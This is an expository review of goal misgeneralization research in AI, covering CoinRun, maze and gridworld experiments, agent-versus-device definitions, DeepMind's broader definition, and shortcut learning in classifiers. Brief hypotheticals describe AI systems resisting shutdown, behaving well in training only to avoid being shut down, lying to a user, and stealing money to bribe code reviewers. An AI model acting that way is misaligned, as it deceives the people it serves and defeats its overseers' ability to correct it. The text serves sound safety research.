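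This is the same ambiguity as in the photographs of wolves in snow, and they compare it with ordinary failures of generalization. They also describe a source of ambiguity that the photographs lack. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the training data contain the information needed to identify the right objective. But an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. Training rewards agents for their behavior, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

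Training might even favor a proxy over the base objective, because a network that pursues a good proxy doesn't have to compute how each action affects the base objective. Similarly, a person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, whereas pain is an immediate reason to avoid it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It does well in training, but if it later has the opportunity, it scatters the dust so that it can keep sweeping.

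### Losing the skill or keeping it

In *2-D Robustness*, a short follow-up note, Mikulik (2019) pointed out that a mesa-optimizer can do badly in new conditions because it breaks down and achieves nothing, or because it competently achieves something other than the base objective. The later definition of goal misgeneralization rests on this distinction. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how much performance drops when conditions change. Mikulik proposed two, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment".

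More robustness therefore isn't always better. If a system has the wrong objective, its developer might prefer it to become thoroughly confused in a new situation, because a system that keeps its skills might use them, for example, to prevent people from shutting it down. As *2-D Robustness* acknowledges, the proposal's drawback is that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately.

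Goal misgeneralization is hard to measure partly because it's unclear what objective to credit a system with. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, meaning a reward function, inferred from the system's behaviour, that the behaviour would maximize. Every system has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. An agent that moves at random could be credited with the objective of making exactly those moves, which it would achieve perfectly. On that reading, no agent could ever lose its capabilities, because it would always be succeeding at something. A usable definition has to exclude objectives that merely repeat the behaviour.

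### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

In 2020 Hubinger used the term "objective robustness" for the ability to keep the right objective under new conditions. Koch, Langosco and colleagues adopted the term in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which presented what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of objective robustness failure. The paper came out of the AI Safety Camp research programme. A revised version, with Langosco as first author, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

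Rohin Shah, who was writing his own paper on the subject, suggested the new name. Langosco and colleagues wanted a single term for the phenomenon, and one that would not be confused with reward misspecification, where the developer has written down the wrong reward. By their account, a system with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and scores highly on that reward, whereas a system that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on its training reward because it pursues something else.

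Langosco and colleagues also avoided calling goal misgeneralization "misaligned mesa-optimization" because they wanted to stress its connection with out-of-distribution generalization and did not want the term to depend on a notion of optimization. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching through plans, and a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective but use unacceptable means to achieve it. The two ideas might coincide under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, but they say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

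They gave the failure its own name because they considered it more dangerous than incompetence. An incapable agent can cause accidents, such as when a self-driving car fails to brake, but little else. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong objective can steer towards states that are arbitrarily bad by the developer's standard. This is an argument about future agents, since the agents in the experiments could do no worse than miss a coin.

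### Agents and devices

The 2021 version informally defined the failure as one in which an agent earns low reward under changed conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimize an objective $R'$ other than the true reward $R$. To decide whether an agent has an objective, Koch and colleagues used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do, even if the goal isn't written anywhere inside the system.

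The 2022 version replaced this with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* describes a system as a device by specifying its output for each input, and as an agent by specifying the function it optimizes. Many systems can be described both ways, and the better description is the one that predicts the behaviour more simply. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, because the desire would not explain the curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A purely reactive system can therefore count as an agent here, although it would not be a mesa-optimizer.

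To apply this, let $\tau$ be a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. For a possible reward function $R$, let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ be the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce that trajectory. The agent need not be perfect, because the calculation allows for some rate of mistakes. For a possible device $d$, let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ be the corresponding probability. Weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. The two weighted averages are called mixtures:

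$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

With infinitely many devices, the second sum becomes an integral. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

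Langosco and colleagues define a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent mixture explains its behaviour there better than the device mixture does. If the device mixture explains the low-reward behaviour better, the policy's capabilities have failed to generalize. The set of possible reward functions limits what counts as a goal, so an agent's objective can no longer be to make exactly the moves it makes.

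"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) gives two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the environment changes. Otherwise, agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail in a new level. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, because developers vary the training environment to get robust skills, and complex environments contain many proxies.

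The conditions don't guarantee the failure, because inductive bias may still favour the intended objective. Drawing on Hubinger and colleagues, Koch and colleagues write that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, easier to predict from what the agent sees, or denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. They add that a large network may be less prone to the failure when the true reward is hard to predict, since it has more capacity to model that reward.

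### Moving the coin

All the main experiments use games adapted from Procgen, a set of simple arcade games with randomly generated levels. Procgen's designers built it to test whether agents generalize to new levels, so an agent that does well on it has probably learned real skills. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right. The researchers then tested the agent on new levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into it by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. A CoinRun agent that another team had trained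 and published behaved the same way when the researchers moved the coin.

Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to identify the coin as the goal when it was always at the end of the level during training. They reply that the problem is hard because of this ambiguity, and that realistic environments will also have proxies that reliably correlate with the reward.

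They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as an objective failure if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels cut objective failures to roughly a third of their frequency without any random coins. Xu and colleagues' video models also needed only a few exceptions to the proxy to learn mostly the right rule.

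Capability failures became somewhat more frequent as the coin moved around more. One reader of the results suggested that these agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not yet become competent at anything more complicated. If so, the count makes the remedy look more complete than it was, because some agents that stopped running to the wall still didn't reach the coin.

### Two mazes and too many keys

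In the first maze game, the goal is a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right-hand corner in training and at a random place in the test. In the test, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Koch and colleagues suggest that in this maze and in CoinRun, the agent prefers a goal based on position because the actions it requires are simple. The agent can keep going right almost regardless of what is on the screen, but to find a coin or cheese it has to recognise it.

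In the second maze, the goal was a yellow line at a random place, so the agent could not rely on position. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the goal's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$). The 2021 version of the experiment used a yellow gem in training and a choice between a yellow star and a red gem in the test, and the agent again followed colour.

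The second maze is good evidence that the agent has a consistent preference that its training data did not determine. It's weaker evidence of a wrong goal, because we can't tell from the reward whether the developer cared about colour or shape. Koch and colleagues say only that going for the star would be undesirable if the developer wanted an agent that collects gems. The wolf classifier and the CoinRun agent are clearer cases, because people agree on the right answer in each.

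The third game involves a different sort of proxy. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up keys by touching them, and each chest it opens uses up one key and earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With 3 keys and 6 chests, for example, every key leads to a reward, so an agent that concentrates on keys does well. With 6 keys and 3 chests, only half the keys are useful.

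In the test levels, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detour brought no extra reward and lowered the agent's return, because a reward counts for less the later it comes. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this proxy partly because keys are less sparse than the rewards for chests. Keys did not coincide perfectly with rewards in training, as the end of the level did with the coin, but they were useful for getting rewards, much like food in the evolution analogy.

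Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This fits the idea that it pursued keys for their own sake. But it was also mistaking a picture of a key for one it could pick up, and its behaviour in those episodes was hardly competent. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal and misunderstand its surroundings in the same run.

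### An actor and a critic that disagree

The researchers trained their agents with PPO, a method that uses two linked networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. Because the critic doesn't choose actions, it can learn to assign high value to different outcomes from the ones the actor learns to bring about.

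Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic's value estimates depended on in CoinRun by comparing them on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The team also mapped the parts of the screen to which the estimates were most sensitive. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers warn that such maps are often hard to read and can't show that the coin had no influence.

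They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. If the actor favored the same states as the critic, it would stop at the wall or return to it. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right every time it got that far ($n = 114$). In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about the thirty-fifth time step, just before the agent passed through the wall.

The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and neither was tracking the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Repairing the critic might not be enough, because an actor could still learn its own proxy from a critic that valued the right thing. The experiment also corrects the usual description of the result, that the agent learned to reach the end of the level. Without the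 permeable wall, "reach the end of the level" and "move right" would have predicted the same behaviour, which is the same kind of ambiguity the experiment had set up for the coin.

### Working out the probability of being an agent

Langosco and colleagues tested their formal definition in a much simpler world, a 20-by-20 grid in which a system can move up, down, left or right. Each accessible square is a possible goal, and all goals have equal weight. A device detects only the type of square in front of it, in the direction of its last move, and responds according to a table.

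For this, the researchers generated four kinds of path by rule instead of training policies. The first takes the shortest route to the goal square used in training. The second takes the shortest route to that same square after the goal has moved elsewhere, which imitates goal misgeneralization. The third imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. It starts in an unfamiliar place and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows. The fourth takes the shortest route to the goal wherever the goal is.

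| Kind of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The logarithms are negative, so a smaller number means a better explanation. For the capability failure, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $p_{\text{agt}}$ gives

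$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + p_{\text{dev}}/p_{\text{agt}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{72 - 69}} = \frac{1}{1 + 20.1} \approx 0.047.$$

The table gives 0.0674, and rounding can explain the gap. If 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anything from 2 to 4, which allows probabilities from 0.018 to 0.119. A difference of about 2.63 gives 0.0674. The figure is only moderately strong evidence for a device because neither description does much better than guessing. Fifty moves chosen at random from four directions have a probability of $(1/4)^{50}$, whose negative logarithm is 69.3.

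In the other three rows, the difference is at least 15, and the probability of being an agent is almost exactly 1. The formula gives the same answer for the misgeneralizing path and the robust path, as it should, since both head efficiently for a square and differ only in reward. The test shows that the definition classifies clean, artificial cases as intended, but it doesn't show how the CoinRun agent would be classified, because the researchers computed the mixtures only for the grid.

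### Where the definition runs out

Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments, and that it's generally hard to choose a useful prior over objectives (the weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$). Dividing everything into agents and devices is also somewhat restrictive. For example, a group of interacting agents doesn't fit naturally into either class.

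The weight given to each goal can greatly change the probability that a system is an agent. In an invented example, a system that is already moving right continues for ten more squares across empty floor to the edge of the grid. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the device mixture gives these ten moves a probability of $3! \cdot 10!/13! = 1/286$. An agent whose goal is the last square gives them a probability of 1/11. If there are 400 equally weighted goals, that goal contributes only 1/4,400 to the agent mixture, and the probability of being an agent is about 6%, ignoring the small contributions of the other goals. If there are only 4 goals, the contribution is 1/44 and the probability is about 87% for the same ten moves.

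In CoinRun, the actor turned out to follow the rule "move right". A system that did only that might well look like a device. The case for calling this one an agent rests on its other behavior, such as jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies in levels it has never seen, which would be much harder to capture in a short table of responses.

The definition also applies only to reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues see a resemblance between goal misgeneralization and classifiers' reliance on unreliable features, but they say that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. For example, the wolf classifier's mistake about a husky could mean either that it can't recognise wolves or that it recognises snow very well. Readers of *2-D Robustness* had already disagreed about a similar error by an image classifier. One called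 it purely a failure of capability, since a classifier is not a mesa-optimizer. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. In 2022, Shah and colleagues chose a definition that includes image classifiers.

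## A wider definition that takes in image classifiers, 2022

In October 2022, Rohin Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind published their own account of goal misgeneralization, a term Langosco and colleagues had confined to reinforcement learning. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, the post announcing the paper, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) claimed that the failure can occur in any learning system, including a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A definition that wide can't rely on reward functions or paths through a grid, so the team had to define capabilities and goals in general terms.

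### Capabilities and goals

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting the prompt or training the model further on a little data. By this standard, a model can have capabilities that it never shows. Shah and colleagues describe the definition as provisional and hope for a better one.

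They define a goal by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour in a setting is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing some task well, without any tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. The same behaviour can count as success at several tasks, so a model can have many goals in one setting and different goals in another.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues did not require the model to have these capabilities. They calculated only whether an agent or a device better explains the low-reward behaviour.

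The extra condition can change how a CoinRun failure is classified. Suppose the agent's network had never learned to tell a coin from the background. The agent would still run skilfully to the far wall, so Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, unless a little tuning could teach the agent to find coins. They repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was evidently hitting coins by accident. That result doesn't show whether the agent could have gone to them after some tuning.

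The researchers used a more practical checklist to choose their examples. The model must do well in training and badly afterwards, visibly keep clear skills, and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. It is easier to show that a model keeps some skills than that it can be tuned to the intended goal, and this difference matters most for classifiers.

Later definitions still take capability into account. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires the agent to remain robustly capable in the new conditions, so that its failure to pursue the right goal is "not just a capability failure".

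### Shields, trees and redundant questions

The first experiment uses a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points. The best policy collects shields while monsters remain, then collects apples.

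Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on those steps could do well by always preferring shields. After the monsters had gone, the 25-step agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, while the 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones. The 25-step agents did take slightly fewer shields and more apples later on. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

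The training data was enough to tell these goals apart, since the agent sometimes earned points for eating apples but never for picking up a shield. The problem, as with Hubinger and colleagues' lamp and button, was that agents with either goal would have done well in training.

In the second experiment, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid, which starts with ten trees. If $n$ trees are standing and there is room for more, a new one appears with probability

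$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right),$$

where $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $n_{\max} = 10$. With nine trees standing, the probability is about 0.29. It falls to about 0.22 with five trees and 0.09 with one, and with none it is one in a million. An agent that chops down the last tree can expect to wait a very long time for another.

The agent learned continuously, without separate episodes. At first it moved at random and rarely felled anything, so any improvement in its chopping brought more reward. Its experience up to then was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it was skilled enough, it cleared the trees in most of the 256 copies of the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time. It then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the grids recovered to between six and nine trees. With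 $r_{\min}$ set to zero, the trees never came back.

This environment has no test phase, so Shah and colleagues treat the agent's experience up to a given moment as its training data and whatever comes next as the test. The agent's own skill caused the shift between the two, much as a system trained to imitate a driver can steer into situations that the driver never met. The agent could correct its error by continuing to learn only because the damage was reversible.

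The third experiment uses no reward and doesn't change the model's parameters. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher generalized correctly to one and three unknowns. When asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?" and, after being told 6, answered 8.

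According to the prompt, the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's goal as asking at least one question before answering. Its behaviour could also be described as copying the format of its examples, which always put a question before the answer. Under a behavioural definition, these descriptions mean the same thing. Gopher also made mistakes in evaluating expressions. Given $6 + u$ and told that $u$ was $-4$, it answered $-4$ instead of 2.

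### Following the wrong leader

The researchers designed those three settings to produce the failure, but their fourth example turned up in an earlier project on agents that learn from others. An agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see the reward it has just received. In training, another character often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after the character had gone.

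In the test, the researchers replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, and they stopped making the partner disappear at random. The agent followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, kept collecting negative reward, and scored far below a policy that moves at random. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could see the negative reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and start exploring.

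For comparison, the researchers gave the same agent an upside-down view of the world. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they call capability misgeneralization. The two cases show why a competent failure can be worse than a helpless one. The training method may have encouraged the agent to follow its partner, though. It never rewarded following, but it did train the agent to predict where the partner was.

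The fifth example also wasn't deliberately constructed, but Shah and colleagues aren't sure it belongs on the list. InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If the fine-tuning had consisted mostly of innocent questions, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the training as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm".

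However, OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness above the other two aims, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case, the model was doing what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters favoured such answers and others opposed them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case remains unclear. Settling it would require knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal.

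The researchers acknowledge that their examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice, because they built many of them to display it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that the examples to date conclusively showed only behavioural goal misgeneralization, which is often hard to tell from capability misgeneralization. This limits what Gopher's "What's 6?" can establish, but it isn't an objection to the definition, which depends only on behaviour and tunability.

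### Two sets of weights for the same choices

Shah and colleagues also give an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past bookings. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights $\theta = [\theta_{\text{cost}}, \theta_{\text{stops}}, \theta_{\text{night}}]$ under which Alice's choices score highest. Alice prefers to pay less, hates stops and dislikes night flights, and her true weights are $[-1, -5, -3]$.

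In each of two bookings, Alice took a non-stop night flight and turned down two alternatives. Her chosen flight cost 7 units in the first booking and 8 in the second. Each rejected flight gives a constraint, because the chosen flight must score at least as high. Under the true weights, the chosen flight in the first booking scores $7(-1) + (-3) = -10$.

| Chosen flight | Rejected flight | Scores with $[-1, -5, -3]$ | Scores with $[1, -5, 2]$ |
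|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 4, one stop, night | $-10 \geq -12$ | $9 \geq 1$ |
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 8, one stop, day | $-10 \geq -13$ | $9 \geq 3$ |
| Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 5, one stop, night | $-11 \geq -13$ | $10 \geq 2$ |
| Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 7, one stop, day | $-11 \geq -12$ | $10 \geq 2$ |

Both sets of weights satisfy all four constraints, although the second describes someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night. The reason is that Alice chose the only non-stop flight both times. Simplified, the constraints become

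$$\theta_{\text{stops}} \leq 3\theta_{\text{cost}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{stops}} \leq \theta_{\text{night}} - \theta_{\text{cost}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{stops}} \leq \theta_{\text{night}} + \theta_{\text{cost}},$$

since the two comparisons with a cheaper night flight amount to the same thing. If stops are bad enough, the other two weights can have either sign. The wrong weights even fit by wider margins, so a learning method that favoured clear wins would lean towards them.

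As an invented test, suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 9. Her true weights give them scores of $-4$ and $-12$, but the wrong weights give them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight.

To decide what this assistant can do, Shah and colleagues assume that tuning means setting its three weights directly. It can then choose the most expensive flight, with weights $[1, 0, 0]$, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that. It can also adopt Alice's true weights, so it meets the capability condition and its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. It meets the condition automatically, because the assumption makes every goal that the features can express a capability. A large neural network doesn't have three labelled weights, so someone has to find out what a little tuning would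 do.

### Rulers, hospitals, smiles and snow

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues say that the problem of spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They give four examples from earlier work and list the same capability for each, "image feature detection".

| Pictures | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | Detect rulers |
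| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital |
| Faces | Detect criminals | Detect smiles |
| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | Detect snow |

The skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. The face classifier came from a controversial attempt to predict criminality, which Shah and colleagues say they do not endorse. Critics suggested that the supposed non-criminals in its data were smiling and the supposed criminals were frowning.

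These are standard examples of shortcut learning, and two of them, the X-rays and the wolves, appeared in that literature before anyone wrote about goal misgeneralization. If they also count as goal misgeneralization, a classifier that competently detects the wrong thing has a misgeneralized goal, and competence no longer distinguishes the two terms. This doesn't fit easily with the paper's discussion of related work, which treats goal misgeneralization as one part of a broader robustness problem and lists "spurious correlations" as one name for that problem.

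The main definition is stricter than the appendix, however. It requires the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, which is much more than detecting features in images. The face classifier almost certainly lacks those capabilities. Nobody has shown that a photograph of a face reveals whether the person is a criminal, so no amount of quick tuning should produce a model that can tell. By the main definition, that case is a capability failure, or simply an impossible task.

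Whether the other three pass is an empirical question, and a study of ordinary shortcuts from the same year comes close to answering it. In a typical classifier, most of the layers turn an input into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to choose a label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the usual way on data with a spurious correlation, then replaced only the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples without the correlation. This amounts to quick tuning, since even on a dataset of 1.2 million pictures it takes minutes on a single graphics processor once the features have been computed.

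They measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of true answer and misleading feature on which a model is least accurate. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, one group is waterbirds on a land background.

| Dataset and misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy, usual training | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
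| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments toxicity: groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

On the two image datasets in particular, the networks had learned much of what they needed for the intended task but gave it too little weight. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with the background matching the bird in every picture, it scored 38.4% on the worst group. The same network scored 94%, without retraining, when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Before this training, it had learned to recognise general image content from a large collection of photographs, which probably helped. Still, many ordinary shortcuts seem to satisfy the capability condition of Shah and colleagues.

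Networks that rely on a spurious cue don't always learn the intended one well. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half, which held the intended cue. When the two halves agreed perfectly in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining only the last layer could still recover the intended cue with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but recovery was much less accurate when it showed a car or a truck. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such limits. Ordinary training learns the intended features well only if they predict the answer with much less noise than the spurious ones do.

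So two classifiers can fail in the same way, both relying entirely on the top digit, yet one counts as a case of goal misgeneralization and the other as a capability failure. Longer tuning might change the second verdict, and Shah and colleagues don't say how quick the tuning has to be. The two classifiers differ in information hidden inside their networks, which no observer could get by watching their answers. This is odd, because the definition otherwise relies on behaviour.

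### Where the two founding papers part

Langosco and colleagues left classifiers out, although they describe both their agents' failures and classifiers' reliance on unreliable features as "competent misgeneralization". Competence therefore doesn't separate the two cases on their account either. In reinforcement learning, they could distinguish capability, which corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, from the goal, which corresponds roughly to the reward function.

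In CoinRun, jumping over a gap is useful whether the agent is heading for the coin or the wall, so an observer can credit it with the skill before settling which goal it has. Apart from processing images, the snow classifier has no skill that would serve either goal in this way, because detecting snow is both its capability and, apparently, its goal. The DeepMind table avoids this problem by listing a capability so general that almost any working image network has it.

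Both definitions fit the facts. Shah and colleagues' definition includes examples such as Gopher, where nobody assigned a reward, but it doesn't clearly separate goal misgeneralization from shortcut learning. Langosco and colleagues keep the two separate by restricting their definition to reinforcement learning, though they don't claim that nothing similar happens elsewhere. They also say that the mapping from situations to reward was underspecified in CoinRun and in their mazes, so the older terms still apply even within reinforcement learning.

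### What coherence excludes

Shah and colleagues set another condition for goal misgeneralization, that "the behaviour must remain coherent". The agent that follows the anti-expert meets this condition, but the agent with the upside-down view does not. Among classifiers, the condition excludes a network whose answers follow no pattern when a picture is blurred or badly lit.

It doesn't rule out the standard shortcuts, because these are coherent almost by definition. A network that relies on the top digit, or on snow, applies its rule reliably to new pictures.

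Where the demand does exclude shortcut learning, it surprisingly excludes networks that rely on the shortcut only partly, because only a network that relies on it completely has a clear wrong goal. The checklist requires a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. The Waterbirds network with a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% after ordinary training gets at least that share right in every group, including birds on the wrong background. A pure background detector would get nearly all of those wrong, so "detect the background" doesn't describe the network's behaviour well. Neither does "detect the bird", because the network makes many more mistakes when the background misleads it.

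A strict reading would also cast doubt on one of the paper's own examples. The 25-step agent in the monster grid fell in the middle of the paper's spectrum, and Shah and colleagues summarise its goal as collecting "apples and shields", without specifying how much it prefers one to the other. If a blend like that counts as a goal, a blend of bird and background should count too. Coherence therefore marks a real difference between failures in which one proxy dominates and failures that are mixed or random, but both kinds occur in agents and in classifiers.

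*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses narrower wording, in which behaviour must competently advance "a high-level goal" other than the intended one. That wording might exclude a snow detector, but it gives no rule for telling a high-level goal from a low-level one.

### Incorrect feedback and underspecified feedback

Shah and colleagues draw a firmer contrast between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is right but underspecified, meaning that several goals fit all the feedback the model received. The contrast matches the older one between outer and inner alignment.

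Correct feedback can be consistent with more than one goal. An imagined assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always meets her friends in restaurants, so its feedback fits both "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers". When a pandemic starts and Alice asks for a video call, the assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant and tells her falsely that a vaccinated person can't catch the disease. Every training set has conditions that never vary, such as the absence of a major war. The extreme case is a system that pursues some other goal but behaves well in training because it knows that its developers would otherwise shut it down. By assumption, it behaves in training exactly as a well-intentioned system would, so correct feedback on its behaviour can't distinguish the two.

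Some cases fit neither category. Relying on the ruler in pictures of lesions is like relying on surgical ink marks, which D'Amour and colleagues class as a structural failure. If doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, the labels can all be correct, so the feedback isn't wrong. But the rule that uses the ruler can still do better in training than the intended one, so the feedback isn't underspecified either. Shah and colleagues can include the case because they require only that both rules do well in training.

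Other cases may belong to both categories. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that human reviewers reward for good pull requests (proposed code changes). Its actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button, and it eventually steals money to bribe them. They present this as goal misgeneralization. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the contrast between incorrect and underspecified feedback but describes a very similar imagined case with two causes. The system is rewarded for each pull request that users deploy, including those with subtle faults, and it also acquires the goal of getting pull requests deployed. The paper says that such categories may not be clearly separable.

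The contrast also assumes that we know what the correct feedback would have been in situations that never came up. In CoinRun we do, because the reward function is a line of code that can be applied to any level. When feedback comes from human raters, as it did for InstructGPT, there is no such function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training agents in situations where the true goal and a proxy differ. It assumes that the reward in those situations reliably favours the true goal, but acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

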